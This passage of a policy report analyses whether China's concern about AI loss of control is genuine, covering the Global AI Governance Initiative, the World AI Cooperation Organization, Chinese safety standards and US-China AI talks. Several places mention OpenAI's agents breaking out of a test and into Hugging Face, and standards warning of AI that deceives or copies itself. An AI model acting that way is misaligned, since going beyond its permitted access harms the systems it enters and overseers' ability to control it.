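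Official concern about loss of control rose instead. In July 2026 Xi named it as a danger of AI. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration later warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American models that had broken out of their tests. In September the government published a third edition of its AI safety framework. It added the risks of autonomous agents, models capable of cyberattacks and systems that might one day improve themselves, according to the Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Guardian report.

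Despite the growing alarm, Chan finds that Chinese policymakers still do not treat AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and worry more about deepfakes, politically unwelcome answers and social unrest. Some of the alarm is about jobs rather than catastrophe. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes fears of unemployment rising sharply over two years and apparently reaching high-level Party officials.

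China's greater concern did not make it more willing to slow down. Gao Wen, the scientist who had written in Party newspapers about the possible extinction of humanity, told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Both men took the danger seriously enough to propose rules, but they rejected a general slowdown.

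*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) finds a similar mixture of views among Chinese technology and policy specialists. Most were sceptical of a slowdown, and many questioned Dario Amodei's motives or doubted that his plan would work. But some influential people said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in a slower pace. They said this privately to American researchers, so it is weaker evidence than a policy would be.

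The official reaction to the American campaign also counts against Drexel's idea that China might use safety to hold America back. In June and July 2026, before Amodei's essay, executives and more than 1,000 employees of American AI companies called for a slower pace. Beijing could have used these appeals if it wanted to slow the American laboratories. According to Zhuang, Chinese media gave them some coverage, but officials made no statement. Officials may have kept quiet because support from Beijing would have damaged the campaign in Washington. But in September the foreign ministry attacked Amodei's proposal. A government hoping for an American slowdown had reason to respond more gently, even though the proposal demanded tighter chip controls.

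The rise in concern does not prove that Chinese leaders were sincere in 2023, because it has other explanations. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing loosens its control over technology companies when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. They describe frontier safety as a growing concern after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that restored the leadership's confidence. On their account, China felt freer to worry about AI once it was no longer so far behind. The dangers had also become more visible. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, even an official who had not believed the pause letter could worry about loss of control.

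The results make it unlikely that lag was the main reason for China's acceptance, since officials described the danger more specifically as the lag shrank. They are weaker evidence against the idea that China wanted calmer relations with Washington, because that motive does not depend on the size of the gap. Drexel's prediction about stricter rules is also partly untested. It applied only if Chinese leaders gave up hope of keeping pace, and Gao's insistence on development suggests that they had not. If the gap widens again, as Tom's Hardware expects, and China suddenly favors binding limits on the most advanced models, that would be good evidence that Drexel was right.

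## The Global AI Governance Initiative and the case that China sought leadership

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of loans and construction abroad. Wu Zhaohui cited the initiative a fortnight later, when he told the Bletchley summit that AI should remain under human control. The initiative and the organisation China has since built on it are the main evidence for the established interpretation that China wanted recognition as a leading rule-maker.

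### The text of October 2023

The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2023, has a short preamble and eleven recommendations. Concordia AI called it the most comprehensive document China had yet issued on international AI governance. The initiative is broad rather than detailed, and almost any government could have written its passages on privacy, bias and ethics.

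The first specific danger listed in the Global AI Governance Initiative is political. The initiative calls on companies that provide AI abroad to respect the sovereignty of the countries they serve and obey their laws. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". The Party has long been concerned with political security, and here it presents that security as a right of every government. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have to follow Chinese censorship law if it served customers in China, and a Chinese company would have to follow European privacy law in Europe.

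The Global AI Governance Initiative also said that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Chinese diplomats generally use "unilateral coercive measures" to mean sanctions, and the obvious example in AI was the American export controls on chips. Washington had tightened those controls only the day before, so the phrase presumably referred to the 2022 version. The "exclusive groups" could include the G7, whose members published their own principles for advanced AI twelve days later.

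On safety, the Global AI Governance Initiative called on governments to fight the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and on major countries in particular to be prudent about military AI. It said governments should test AI according to its level of risk and manage different categories differently. It also said developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Concordia AI thought the reference to terrorism suggested that China might want countries to share information about such misuse.

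These provisions could apply to a frontier model, but the Initiative does not mention frontier models, say what should happen to a system that fails a test, or explain how people might lose control of an AI system. The preamble's statement that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity" could refer to AI's benefits as easily as to a catastrophe. The English version never uses the word "safety". The translators evidently preferred "security" for *anquan*, even in "ensuring social security", which refers to public safety rather than pensions.

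The Global AI Governance Initiative called for countries to make decisions by consensus, take "a gradual approach" and fully respect differences between national policies. It also called for developing countries to have more of a voice and receive help, and supported "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". Rules made this way could not force much on any country, including China. The signatories of the pause letter had believed there was no time for a gradual approach.

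A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised the core of the initiative on the day of the launch. The summary covered the testing system, the exclusive groups, the developing countries and the UN institution. It left out terrorism, military AI and the sentence on human control, although it called for AI to be "controllable". The spokesperson presented the initiative as "blueprints" for international rule-making and as a companion to Xi's three earlier initiatives on development, security and civilisation. A ministry that mainly wanted to alarm other governments would probably have emphasised the danger more.

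### How it compares with the Bletchley process

The two projects can be compared as they stood in November 2023.

| | Bletchley process | Global AI Governance Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Who convenes | The government that hosts each summit, beginning with Britain | China wrote the text, but wanted talks on an institution to take place within the UN |
| Who belongs | Those the host invites: 28 countries and the EU in 2023, with companies and experts | Any government, organisation, company or individual, with nothing to sign |
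| Which danger comes first | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | Political interference, then terrorism and exclusion from the technology, then loss of human control |
| What remedy | Joint research, testing by developers, national policies based on risk | Testing by risk level, open-source AI, help for developing countries, an end to technology barriers |
| Who would hold authority | Each government at home | Each government at home, and perhaps a UN institution later |

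The British and Chinese proposals both included testing, and neither would have given an outside body the power to stop a laboratory. The two governments differed more over which problem to solve. Britain built its summit around what the most capable models might do, while China's drafters were at least as concerned with who would be allowed to have AI and who would write the rules.

### The argument from standing

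On the reading that China sought standing, Bletchley let it take part but gave it no control over the agenda. Britain chose the subject, the guests and, on the second day, who could attend which meetings. China could not gain recognition as a rule-maker by attending another country's summit, but it would lose influence by staying away. It therefore signed the declaration at Bletchley, which placed it publicly among the AI powers, and developed its own process, where it could choose the subject. Accepting the sentence about catastrophic harm was, on this reading, a small concession in return for taking part.

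The sequence of events broadly fits the case that China sought leadership. China had its own text ready two weeks before the summit, so Wu arrived with a Chinese position instead of having to react to a British one. China's ambassador also sent the initiative to the UN secretary-general on 23 October (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). But the initiative cannot have been retaliation for China's exclusion from the leaders' session, which had not yet happened. Chinese officials had known since early September what Britain wanted to discuss, and that may have affected the timing. It is just as likely that they wanted something new for Xi to announce at the Belt and Road Forum.

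Officials also made some use of the initiative at home. The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards held a series of meetings during the week of the Bletchley summit. Gao Lin, a senior official of the Cyberspace Administration, proposed at the meetings that the initiative guide the development of standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. His other three proposals were to discuss the initiative at major events, promote it on various platforms and make it a key part of international exchanges, so he seems to have been thinking mostly about publicity.

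One difficulty with this argument is that the governments China might have wanted to impress in 2023 wanted different things. China would have had to show concern about dangerous models for Washington and London to accept it as a responsible AI power, and signing the Bletchley Declaration served that aim. To lead the developing countries, it would have done better to talk about access, and the initiative mainly served this second aim.

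### Whether the initiative was a rival to Bletchley

The initiative seems to have been compatible with the Bletchley process. Wu cited it on stage at Bletchley, which would have been odd if the two were competing. Nothing in its text discouraged governments from attending the summit or signing the declaration. The declaration's signatories welcomed help for developing countries and allowed for different national approaches.

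One could therefore see the two as complementary. A few governments with advanced laboratories, or with allies that had them, could study the most dangerous models, while a much larger group worked on access, training and general rules. A government without a frontier laboratory, such as Kenya's, has good reasons to want both. An AI system that escaped human control could harm countries that had never been invited to a summit, so it is also reasonable to want them in the discussion.

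The clause on exclusive groups is hard to reconcile with the complementary view. By China's standard, the testing arrangement Sunak announced on 2 November looks rather like such a group, though testing models together does not stop anyone else from building them. The two projects also differed on open-source AI, which China recommended without reservation and several participants at Bletchley thought dangerous.

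"Rival" was too strong a word for the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, when it was a list of principles with no members, budget or meetings. The word became more accurate later, when China founded an organisation that governments had to decide whether to join.

### The UN resolution and the 2025 action plan

China first pursued its ideas through the UN. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, computing power, data and rules to develop and use AI themselves. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. China had supported an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that March. Neither resolution was binding or covered military AI.

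The Chinese resolution carried over the initiative's promises to developing countries and toned down its complaints. It called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, which the United States could accept without agreeing that its chip controls violated that principle. The resolution was a diplomatic success, and it is evidence against the idea that the two powers were already leading separate camps. But it is little evidence of fear of AI, because China had persuaded 140 countries to support a fairer distribution of the technology.

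The UN also moved towards a permanent forum in August 2025, when the General Assembly set out the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, points out that these bodies cannot produce binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty.

On 26 July 2025 China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan covers safety more fully than the 2023 text did. It calls for timely risk assessment, sharing of information about threats, emergency responses, and more research on making models easier to interpret. Most of its thirteen sections cover other subjects, such as digital infrastructure, data, energy use and AI in public services. The White House had published its own plan for "winning the race" three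 days earlier, so China could present itself as the cooperative power.

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi promoted the idea at a summit of Pacific economies that November. By June 2026, Chinese officials were inviting all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

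### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Xi opened the World AI Conference the next day and presented WAICO as China's response to calls from the Global South. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

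Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the resulting 37 by region:

| Region | Signatories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 16 | China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan |
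| Africa | 13 | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Serbia, Georgia |

Only four of the 37 signatories had been at Bletchley: China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. India, which signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, is not among the 37. The conference that week drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most of China's guests had not signed.

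According to Magliveras, WAICO's purposes under the agreement are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries, and address AI's risks together. Its work includes matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, aligning national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. The agreement confines WAICO to civilian AI. None of the functions Magliveras lists would let WAICO inspect a laboratory or halt the training of a model, although he thinks it could produce binding principles without a further treaty.

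A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must attend a plenary session. Members are supposed to reach consensus, but if every effort to do so fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, for example, at least 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough. Under these rules, China has one vote and no veto.

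China's influence is more likely to come from hosting the organisation and helping to pay for it. Members will pay annual contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, with possible adjustments for their level of development. The Council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. At the conference Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

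The same report describes WAICO as a push to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system. In 2023 China supported talks on an AI institution within the UN framework, but it has since founded one that belongs to no UN body. Chinese officials could point out that one of WAICO's listed functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work. Guterres did not seem to object, and the UN was moving slowly. Still, if China had cared only about having some global institution, it could have put its money and effort into the UN's own dialogue. Its decision to found a separate organisation in Shanghai suggests that it also wanted to be the founder.

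The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras worries that WAICO could begin work with hardly any members and that its future would be in doubt if few others followed. With only three members, two could hold a plenary session, and both would have to agree. China ratified first. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported in November that the standing committee of its legislature had approved the agreement, which by then had 38 founding members.

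Russia's government accepted the agreement the same month. It is unclear whether a third country had done so by then. The Russian site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that members had already held a first summit in Beijing, where an Iranian diplomat asked for affordable access to computing power and models and complained of unilateral coercive measures. His colleagues proposed a department for AI ethics. The newspaper gives inconsistent dates for Iran's signature, so its account needs some caution.

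### Doubts about the organisation's reach

Kendra Schaefer, a specialist whose comments DigiChina collected, calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. She thinks Xi is betting that developing countries will find a Shanghai alternative attractive because they cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules made in institutions they did not build.

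Schaefer thinks this offer is better than most, but China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have not been particularly successful. She will not believe WAICO is gaining real traction until a broader range of countries signs. The eight countries that signed at the end of July did not add much breadth, since none has a large AI industry. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union joined in July.

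China may be trying to change that. According to the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo, the Brussels news service Rapporteur reported in October 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had invited the European Commission to join. The European Union had already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. An invitation is easy to make, and China could point to a refusal as proof that it had not excluded anyone.

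WAICO could matter even without Western members. The subtitle of the Business Times article claims that the organisation does not need authority to shape how the world uses AI. If members train their officials on Chinese courses, buy Chinese systems and adopt the technical standards those systems already meet, China will in practice have made many of their rules. SESEC considers it an open question whether the organisation will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards, because most members have limited technical abilities of their own.

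Schaefer makes a related point when she describes WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto China's AI "stack", the chips, models and software on which other products depend. That would bring China money and influence as well as respect. China probably wants both standing and customers, and either motive would lead to much the same behaviour.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks China's promises matter in countries without a frontier laboratory, which is most of the world. But she finds China's claim to belong to the developing world less and less convincing, and she doubts that Beijing would put diversity and equality above its own political preferences. For example, Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project, even though it says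 it respects other cultures.

### Whether leadership would require real commitments

If Xiaomeng Lu is right that China cannot lead on AI without addressing other countries' concerns, a bid for standing could still produce action, though sceptics sometimes treat such a bid as insincere. As an example of those concerns, she mentions the 2025 Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 200 prominent figures, including AI researchers and former heads of state, urged the UN to set binding limits on AI development. She thinks China's leaders have most reason to respond to the concerns of countries whose choice of models will affect the competition with America.

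If China proposed that WAICO's members test powerful models for dangerous abilities before release, a minister in Jakarta choosing between suppliers could ask whether the Chinese models had passed. If they had not, China would look foolish in front of the people it wanted to impress, and it could avoid that only by testing its own models. China's leaders would have this reason to test even if they did not fear AI at all. China's promise to stop nuclear tests is a partial precedent, because concern for its image seems to have helped overcome the army's objections.

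The argument's weakness is that the minister may never ask. The agreement and the little news of their meetings suggest that WAICO's members have so far wanted access to technology. Chinese officials have addressed them accordingly. In October 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that global governance could not become fairer unless the Global South gained more capacity, and that every country had a right to the basic means of developing AI independently. The Turkish report on his remarks, *Çin, yapay zeka işbirliği örgütüne daha fazla ülke katılımını olumlu karşılayacak*, contains nothing about losing control of AI. China can please these members with training courses and cheap models. Lu's mechanism works only if the audience cares about safety, and the governments that have pressed hardest for testing are mostly outside the organisation.

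Xi nevertheless chose the conference that launched WAICO to warn publicly of losing control of AI. He had little need to give that warning if he was only trying to attract countries that wanted cheaper technology. Lu notes that Xi had also given AI safety more attention a few days earlier, at a national science and technology conference. Western governments and scientists were certain to read the Shanghai speech, so the warnings may have been meant for them, but the earlier remarks are harder to explain that way because most of that audience was Chinese.

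China's commitments still lagged behind its speeches in July 2026. According to Lu, it concentrated on the safety of applications and placed only modest requirements on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build those applications. Schaefer expected that to change soon, with more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. Such rules would make Lu's argument look stronger, but they would not settle why China adopted them, since a government that simply feared its own models would do the same. If China imposed a burdensome limit on its own laboratories without advertising it abroad, that would be much harder to explain as a bid for standing.

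## The case that the concern was real: what China did at home and in talks with Washington

Most of the Chinese government's statements about AI's dangers, from Bletchley to Xi's Shanghai speech, reached foreigners who might reward it for making them. The case that its concern was real therefore depends mostly on whether it accepted disadvantages at home to reduce those dangers. The best evidence would be measures that burden Chinese laboratories in order to prevent a loss of control over AI, and that no foreign audience would notice, such as a clause in a technical standard that only Chinese compliance staff read.

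By this test the evidence from 2023 is poor. It improves from 2024, although few of the later measures cost Chinese laboratories much.

### The rules of 2023

According to Singer and Sheehan, the Cyberspace Administration's April 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and of everything their models produced. No developer could do that, because a large model learns from an enormous amount of unchecked text. Chinese scholars held round tables and published suggestions for softening the draft, and Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied for similar changes. The regulators adopted many of these changes in the final version that July.

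The draft would have burdened Chinese companies enough to show that regulators were seriously worried, but they were mostly worried about what chatbots might tell people. Singer and Sheehan describe the draft as the regulators' usual approach, already applied to recommendation algorithms in 2022, when regulators told platforms to "actively transmit positive energy". Regulators then softened the draft. If they would relax even their control of information to help Chinese companies catch up, they were unlikely to hold those companies back over a danger that seemed more remote.

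The final measures cover only services for the public in China and exempt research and development. That scope makes sense if the worry is what users read, but it leaves out much of what the Western scientists feared, because people could lose control of a system while its makers were still training or testing it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. The 2023 measures would not have covered the same accident at a Chinese company, though hacking is a crime in China.

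In October 2023 the science ministry and nine other departments published measures for the ethical review of research, in force from that December. These apply before a project begins. Institutions that work in sensitive areas of AI must set up an ethics committee, and for some kinds of research outside experts must review the committee's decision as well. Three of those kinds concern AI:

- systems that can mobilise public opinion;
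- highly autonomous decision-making systems, where safety or health is at stake;
- combinations of human and machine that strongly affect people's behaviour or emotions.

The first is about social stability. The second could cover a powerful model that acts on its own, although the drafters may have been thinking of driverless cars. The ministry had a way to stop dangerous research early. But a committee inside the institution that wants to do the research makes the initial judgement, and the measures do not mention loss of control of general-purpose models.

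TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published a draft security standard for generative AI the same month. It lists 31 security items, most of which concern forbidden content, discrimination and people's rights. Companies also had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen samples of their training data by hand, and at least 96% of those had to pass.

Such a check can show whether a dataset is full of illegal material, but it will almost never find rare and dangerous knowledge. Suppose that one document in a million explains how to make a virus more infectious. The chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one of them is

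P = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

A dataset of a billion documents would contain roughly a thousand such texts, and inspectors who sampled 4,000 documents would have about a 0.4% chance of seeing one. The committee had designed the test for content control, so it is little evidence of concern about catastrophe.

Concordia AI noted in October 2023 that officials could still use these tools against frontier risks. A regulator who can keep a chatbot off the market because of its political answers could do the same to a model that gives good instructions for making a nerve agent. This would require competent testers and an order from above, but no new system of law. The inaction of 2023 is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that leaders were not alarmed, since they could have moved quickly if they had been. For the same reason, China could tighten its rules with little warning.

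### Party documents, standards and a law

The final version of TC260's standard, from early 2024, went further than the draft. Besides the general reference to long-term risks, the committee told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI that could help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. The scientists at Ditchley had worried about the same dangers. The committee was writing in Chinese for engineers and compliance staff, and hardly any foreign government would have rewarded China for it, so the passage is good evidence that some officials, or the experts who drafted for them, took the warnings seriously.

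However, it did not demand much. A company had to show that its data and its chatbot's answers passed the tests for forbidden content, but all it had to do about weapons and self-copying was pay attention to them.

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee told officials to set up an oversight system for AI safety. The instruction is one sentence in a long decision on reform, in a passage on public security that also deals with food, medicines and biological hazards. Such a decision matters far more to Chinese officials than a speech abroad, because ministries have to report on how they carried it out. But the Central Committee did not describe the danger, and *anquan*, the word translated here as "safety", covers censorship as well as the risk of AI escaping human control.

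TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published that September, listed the risks that people could use AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that a future AI might become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control. The September 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. Companies don't have to follow the framework. TC260 published it in English as well as Chinese, so the committee probably had foreign readers in mind too.

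Officials also began to prepare for accidents. The State Council included AI safety in its revised national emergency plan of February 2025, and TC260 worked on guidance for how companies should respond when a generative AI service goes wrong. This is literal bottom-line thinking. These preparations could help after a loss of control, but also after a flood of fake videos during a riot, so they are weak evidence of which one officials expect.

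China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which is binding. The amended law has been in force since 1 January 2026. The article tasks the state with supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight, but it gives laboratories no specific duty. The State Council had planned to submit a separate AI law in 2023 and again in 2024, but dropped it from its 2025 plan.

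These documents name catastrophic dangers more and more clearly, but none requires a Chinese laboratory to hold back its most capable model until outsiders have tested it for those dangers. Such a requirement would have been the clearest sign that China was willing to make sacrifices to reduce them.

### What the companies promised

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. Their promises included having people attack their models to find weaknesses and being more open about how they manage safety. Zhipu had gone further that May, when it joined Western companies at the Seoul summit in promising to say in advance which risks would be intolerable.

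Signing required little of the companies, and there is little evidence that it changed how they tested. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, graded seven AI companies on safety in July 2025 and gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. Its graders relied heavily on what companies publish, so they may have underrated work that Chinese firms do privately or for regulators. The best American company got only a C+, so the Western firms whose heads had signed the extinction statement did not set a demanding example.

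Chinese companies also had little reason to spend money on such tests. Their regulator could keep a chatbot off the market because of its political answers, but the standard set no pass mark for biological weapons.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

After the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers*, drew on dozens of interviews and several hundred Chinese documents to work out who built it and what it was for.

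The association's founders were mostly people who had been warning about AI for years. Its members include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who had signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing. The association, which gives a Tsinghua University address, is a network of existing institutions, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Canada, France and India had organized their institutes similarly. According to Singer and colleagues, the network structure let the government avoid choosing one institution over the others.

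The China Center for Information Industry Development is a surprising member of the association. It belongs to the industry ministry and helps run more than twenty industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, but has little history in AI safety. It may be there for administrative support, and Singer and colleagues think it might also represent the interests of development, as a balance to the safety experts. The association's name includes both interests, with "safety" before "development" in English but *fazhan* ("development") before *anquan* ("safety") in Chinese.

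CnAISDA's main work was to represent China abroad and advise the government at home. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself, as the British and American institutes do. Some of its members do test models, checking for answers that would harm China's image and sometimes for dangerous abilities, such as telling users how to make dangerous chemicals. Outsiders can't always tell how good these tests are.

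Singer and colleagues think the experts behind CnAISDA were genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government backed them mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. CnAISDA is therefore better evidence of belief among the scientists than among the leaders who let them proceed. Its launch counts somewhat against the tactical reading, because by February 2025 the new American administration was more interested in AI's opportunities than in its safety, and had little to offer China in return for a safety institute. The launch is still consistent with the reading that China sought standing, because other governments in Paris were watching.

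Singer and colleagues think the association could matter later. Academics in China often carry ideas to officials, and a scientist who speaks for the country abroad has a stronger claim to be heard at home. Singer and colleagues thought a recent speech by Xi suggested that the association might already be influencing the leadership, but they wrote in 2025 that its international work had not yet produced substantial safety policy in China. A diplomatic body might thus create pressure for domestic rules that the leadership had not planned when approving it, much as China's arms-control experts came to have their own reasons to stay in the disarmament talks.

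### The rush to deploy after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave the leadership a chance to show whether it preferred speed or caution. Premier Li Qiang and Xi soon met the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Singer and Sheehan report that the leaders encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI across critical infrastructure. In August the State Council set targets under its "AI Plus" programme for AI agents and other smart applications to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

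Connecting AI to the power grid and setting a target for the use of agents are the policies hardest to reconcile with the view that China's concern was real. Someone who expected to lose control of AI would be reluctant to do either. But China's leaders may have thought that existing models were safe enough and that only much more powerful ones would escape control. The American and British governments, which had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, were promoting AI at home too. A government can also fear losing control of AI but fear economic decline more.

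The economy was a large part of the reason. After DeepSeek, Beijing felt technologically strong, which in the past had led it to tighten control, but the economy was still weak. Singer and Sheehan say this was the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and the state of the economy had pushed policy in opposite directions, so past behaviour became a poor guide to what Beijing would do next.

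China still placed only modest duties on foundation models in July 2026, when Xi warned of losing control of AI. By then his government was asking for monitoring and emergency plans while promoting the use of AI agents in every industry. One would expect this of leaders who think the danger is real but distant, or more likely to come from someone else's laboratory. It fits poorly with the alarm in the extinction statement.

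### Geneva and the decision to use nuclear weapons

Talks with Washington are a weaker test of China's sincerity than its domestic rules, because the United States is one of the governments that might reward China for expressing concern. But the talks can show what Chinese officials were willing to discuss, and whether they kept talking when they got nothing in return.

Xi and Biden agreed in California in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. China's science ministry, internet regulator and two economic agencies played only a supporting role,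 according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The article concludes that China treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations, as it had earlier treated climate talks, while the Americans saw them as a way to manage risk.

The make-up of the Chinese delegation supports the milder tactical explanation, that China wanted calmer relations. It does not show that China thought the danger was imaginary, because Beijing often lets diplomats lead on technical subjects. The Chinese side also objected at the meeting to American restrictions on its AI industry, and the Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The two sides held no second round for more than two years.

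The one concrete result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addresses a catastrophic risk, and in one respect it is more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It was also easy to make, because neither army is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles, neither side can inspect the other's command system, and the promise did not affect any AI laboratory.

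The timing slightly strengthens the case that China's concern was real. Biden's party had lost the presidential election eleven days earlier, so he could offer little in exchange. Xi may have wanted to leave something in place for the next administration, but he can't have expected better access to chips from a president with two months left in office.

### A dialogue with two names

Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. In *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) described the September meeting as the two countries' first official talks on AI alone since Trump returned to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese.

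Bessent wanted the two countries to agree on the main risks and gave runaway agents and non-state actors as examples, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). He also held OpenAI's managers responsible for the Hugging Face attack and said laboratories were free to slow down at any time. In 2023 the American representative at the Security Council had not mentioned loss of control. By 2026 Washington counted it among the main risks, and Chinese officials no longer had to wonder whether only fringe American scientists believed in it.

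On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both governments' texts, which differ mainly in one term. Trump dislikes "artificial intelligence" and has told his government to use "super intelligence" (SI) instead.

| | American account | Chinese account |
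|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. The American text applies the term to any AI, including a chatbot that helps with homework, whereas the scientists who signed the warnings use it for a machine that would greatly surpass people. China's preference for "AI" therefore does not show that Beijing doubts the danger or that Washington is more alarmed.

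The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher. It was unclear to him how, if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, either government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A hotline would help, but someone would have to decide when to use it. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a hacking attack or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

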